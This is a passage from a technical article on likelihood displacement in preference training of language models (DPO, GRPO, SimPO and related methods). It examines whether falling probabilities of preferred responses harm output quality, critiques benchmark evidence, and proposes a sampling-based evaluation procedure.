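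This is good evidence that preventing the fall prevents the collapse, but weaker evidence that the fall is the original cause. The penalty also keeps the model closer to its previous version, which could stabilise training against other problems. For example, the collapse might instead occur because the software that generates responses computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. A control with an equally strong penalty on changes in either direction would help separate these explanations. The ordinary KL penalty did little to restrain the model in these runs because its coefficient was only 0.001.

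In earlier work that the study cites, Jin and colleagues report that PPO is more stable than GRPO in the same kind of search training. The value model may explain why. If a good query raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6 but the final answer is wrong, the exact advantages would be +0.1 for the query and −0.6 for the answer, whereas GRPO gives both the same negative advantage. In practice, how closely PPO approximates the exact advantages depends on its value model and how it estimates them. Deng and colleagues report no likelihoods for PPO, so its greater stability doesn't show that it kept correct answers from becoming less likely.

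## Does a larger fall mean worse output?

A larger fall in the probability of preferred responses doesn't reliably mean a worse model. Penalising the fall kept the search agents' training from collapsing. In the mathematics runs, however, positive-only training usually raised the likelihood of correct answers more than ordinary GRPO did, yet gave lower accuracy. The effect on quality depends on which responses gain the lost probability, which varies with the task and with how far training has moved the model.

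For long responses, the fall itself does almost no direct harm. If $q(y)$ is the quality of a response, training changes the average quality of a model's answers to a prompt by

$$\Delta Q = \sum_y \Delta\pi(y \mid x)\, q(y).$$

A 200-token response in which every token has probability one half has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$. The model would practically never write it, before or after training, so it contributes almost nothing to the sum. A fall in its probability matters only as a sign of what has happened to other good responses. The model does write one-token answers, so a fall in their probability affects its output directly. In the single-token runs of Razin and colleagues, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96, and the lost probability sometimes moved to a token with the opposite meaning, such as from "No" to "Yes".

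### Quality peaks at a middling likelihood

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) compared likelihood directly with output quality. They trained two of Cohere's Command R chat models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a larger private dataset, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss adapted from SLiC-HF. They tried six values of each loss's main constant.

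To measure quality, they compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models. A reward model scored both answers in each comparison, and the win probability was $\sigma$ of the difference in scores, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The best models had neither the highest likelihood for preferred responses nor the widest margin. Win probability tended to peak in the middle of the range, and DPO and IPO models with very wide margins gave worse answers, especially after 1,000 steps. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line did. Its typical error was 24% smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26% smaller for the other, though some of this improvement is automatic because such a curve can always fit the same points at least as well as a line. Answer length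 doesn't seem to explain the result, as it had no significant correlation with likelihood for either model.

Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a modest fall to diversity. Within each objective, models with lower likelihoods used a wider variety of word sequences across their answers. Too much variety hurt, and changes in the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens were a warning sign. If the preferred response's next token has a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative has 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits. It rises to 1 bit when both have 0.5, and returns to 0.72 when the preferred token has dropped to 0.2. Entropy that rises and then falls can therefore mean that other tokens have overtaken the preferred one. In the DPO and IPO runs, the point where entropy began to fall often coincided with the peak in win probability. The hinge runs went wrong while entropy was still rising.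 Their ten most probable tokens together lost probability, so the model more often picked a token outside them.

These correlations don't show that the fall improved the models. Early in training, a model learns to write answers that the judge rates highly, and as its style changes, answers written by other models may become less likely. Later, more of the same training makes its answers worse. Quality would then peak at a moderate likelihood even if the likelihood had no effect on quality.

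Shi and colleagues ran a second, more informative experiment that changed the likelihood more directly, by adding a supervised term on the preferred response to DPO, with four weights and three values of $\beta$. Quality barely changed when the term had little effect on the likelihood, and when the term did raise the likelihood, quality didn't always improve and could end up below its best. Keeping the preferred response probable is therefore not a safe goal in itself, at least for the kind of open-ended prompts they mostly used.

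### Open questions and questions with one answer

On factual questions, however, Shi and colleagues found that models with higher likelihoods for the preferred UltraFeedback responses recalled facts better. They tested this on NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA, two sets of questions with short answers. The trend remained when they graded the answers with GPT-4o instead of word matching, so differences in phrasing probably don't explain it.

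The number of good answers may explain the difference. One of their open-ended prompts asks for a description of a house for sale, and five models wrote five different, usable descriptions. If training makes one of these less likely, the probability it loses can go to another. But only one person followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister. If "Campbell-Bannerman" loses probability, some may go to another spelling of his name, and the rest goes to wrong answers.

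Mathematics problems also usually have a single correct result. Many solutions can lead to it, but one wrong step can spoil everything after it. In one case, SimPO cut a model's accuracy on reasoning problems from 73.5% to 37.5%. If a solution takes ten steps and each has the same independent chance of being right, that chance fell from 97.0% to 90.7%. A change of that size might be hard to notice in an essay. The researchers who reported the drop attribute it to catastrophic preference shift, in which the lost probability goes to responses unlike those in the training data.

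Accuracy also fell after DPO. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 44.3% of problems after supervised fine-tuning but 35.4% after DPO, slightly below the 36.3% it solved before either stage. Llama-3.2-1B fell only from 50.5% to 49.6%. A loss of accuracy after DPO or SimPO doesn't by itself show that displacement caused it, since poorly chosen training settings can damage a model in many ways.

SimPO also doesn't always harm reasoning. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports that SimPO and other variants ease some of DPO's problems, including the very rapid fall in the probability of the dispreferred response, and partly improve results on mathematical reasoning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues observed in *SPO* that SimPO and CPO are both prone to over-optimisation, in which further training makes the model worse. In the side-by-side runs, SimPO usually lowered the probability of preferred responses and CPO usually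 raised it. If both can degrade a model, the direction of that probability isn't enough to predict which runs will get worse.

Some tests would fail to detect the damage anyway. Meng and colleagues found that all the preference objectives they tried largely preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that SimPO scored about the same as DPO. Evaluators commonly score such tests by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. If every option loses the same share of its probability to some unlisted response, the score stays the same, even though the model may now write something different when it answers freely.

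### Correcting the fall or correcting the run

If the fall harms a model, preventing it should improve the model's scores. Chen and colleagues' reward calibration, which rebalances the two update weights, is one test of this. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Objective | Mistral-7B, uncorrected | Mistral-7B, corrected | Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | Qwen2.5-7B, corrected |
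|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 | 36.20 | 45.07 | 45.18 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DIL-LSIF | 36.23 | 36.38 | 45.12 | 45.35 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

DPO's gain of 12.18 points on Mistral-7B is doubtful evidence that displacement ruins a model. Over 99% of the gain comes from MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC, where the uncorrected DPO and DDRO models had identical scores of 11.66, 29.12 and 22.70. Two damaged models would be unlikely to match to the second decimal place unless both were choosing their answers without regard to the question.

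The uncorrected DPO model solved 37.60% of GSM8K problems, about as many as the models with normal scores, while the DDRO model solved none. A model that can write out correct solutions shouldn't do worse than random guessing on ARC's science questions, most of which have four options. The low DPO scores may therefore reflect a numerical failure during testing, or scores from different checkpoints, more than a loss of ability.

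TI-DPO, a variant of DPO, is another reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues list the same update weights for both methods. If equal weights were enough to badly damage Mistral-7B, TI-DPO should have damaged it too, but the model trained with TI-DPO scored 36.20 with or without the correction.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raises scores by at most 1.33 points, and DIL-BCE gains the most. Without the correction, DIL-BCE scored lowest of all, about a point below DPO, even though its likelihood curves had looked more stable than DPO's. The curves would have been a poor guide to how these objectives ranked on the benchmarks.

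The runs on Pythia-2.8B, where both DPO and SimPO caused displacement, are better evidence of harm. The correction raised the ARC score from 34.04 to 37.12 for DPO and from 32.59 to 37.03 for SimPO, though scores on some other benchmarks fell. Chen and colleagues also had another language model judge open-ended answers, and the corrected DPO model won 70.56% of comparisons against the baseline. The corrected DIL-BCE model, which had less displacement to correct, won 51.43%.

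Reward calibration may help for a reason unrelated to displacement, though, because it also shortens the training step. With $r = d_w/d_l$ as the ratio of the weights, the squared length of a plain gradient step on one pair is proportional to

$$d_w d_l \left( r\,|s_w|^2 + \frac{|s_l|^2}{r} - 2\, s_w \!\cdot\! s_l \right).$$

The correction keeps the product $d_w d_l$ fixed and sets $r$ to $|s_l|/|s_w|$, the value that minimises the bracket. This makes the DPO step in the earlier worked example 16% shorter. If the gradient lengths were 2 and 20 instead of 2 and 3, the step would shrink from 18.4 to 4.0 in units of $\eta d$. AdamW doesn't fully cancel occasional spikes of this kind. Chen and colleagues smooth the ratio over recent updates, so the shortening is less exact in practice, but shorter steps alone could still let a run recover if unusually large steps had destabilised it.

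They also used one learning rate per model for every objective. The rate for Mistral-7B was so low that the healthy runs may have stayed close to the starting model and scored alike regardless of how the probability of the preferred responses changed. The rate for Pythia-2.8B was much higher, so instability is a serious alternative explanation for the weak uncorrected scores. Running plain DPO at several lower rates would help to separate the effect of instability from that of the fall in probability. If a lower rate restored the scores while the preferred responses still lost probability, the high learning rate would be the more likely cause.

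A newer method, ComPO, avoids the ordinary gradient step on pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, make small random changes to the model, check whether each one raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, and combine the results into an update. They report better length-adjusted win rates on Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement. Quality and likelihood improved together, but the higher likelihood may not have caused the better quality, because ComPO also changes how the model learns from those pairs.

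### Sampling and grading the trained model's answers

Likelihood curves and benchmark averages leave out which responses gained the lost probability. Researchers could estimate this by sampling answers from the model before and after training and grading them:

1. Train every objective from the same starting model, at several learning rates, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. At each checkpoint, record the log-probability of held-out preferred responses, the margin and the KL divergence from the starting model.
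3. Sample several answers to each held-out prompt. A program can check mathematics results, while judges who don't know which model wrote an answer can compare open-ended answers with the preferred response.
4. Compare checkpoints that have moved equally far from the starting model but differ in how much probability the preferred responses have lost.

The share of sampled answers that are at least as good as the preferred response estimates the total probability of good answers. Suppose two training runs each lower the preferred response's log-probability by 20, but this share rises from 60% to 70% in one run and falls from 60% to 35% in the other. Output has improved in the first run and become much worse in the second, even though their likelihood curves could be identical.

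Matching the checkpoints by distance is important because, after the same number of steps, one objective may still be improving while another is past its peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation under DPO, IPO and SLiC at different KL budgets, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

The sampling settings also affect the result. Shi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities and rescales them, and then sampled from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 75%. With two possible tokens at 0.80 and 0.20, these settings always produce the first. They still do at 0.64 and 0.36, so the preferred token can lose a fifth of its probability without changing the output. Slightly below 0.64, the alternative goes from never appearing to appearing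 in about a quarter of samples. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off would show the model's actual probabilities, and a second set of samples with ordinary settings would show what users receive.

Detecting rare failures takes far more samples. Researchers need about 3,000 samples for a prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that occurs once in a thousand attempts. They should also choose prompts where a bad answer would matter. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, DPO sharply lowered refusal rates on unsafe requests, which researchers would have missed if they had graded only house descriptions and mathematics solutions.
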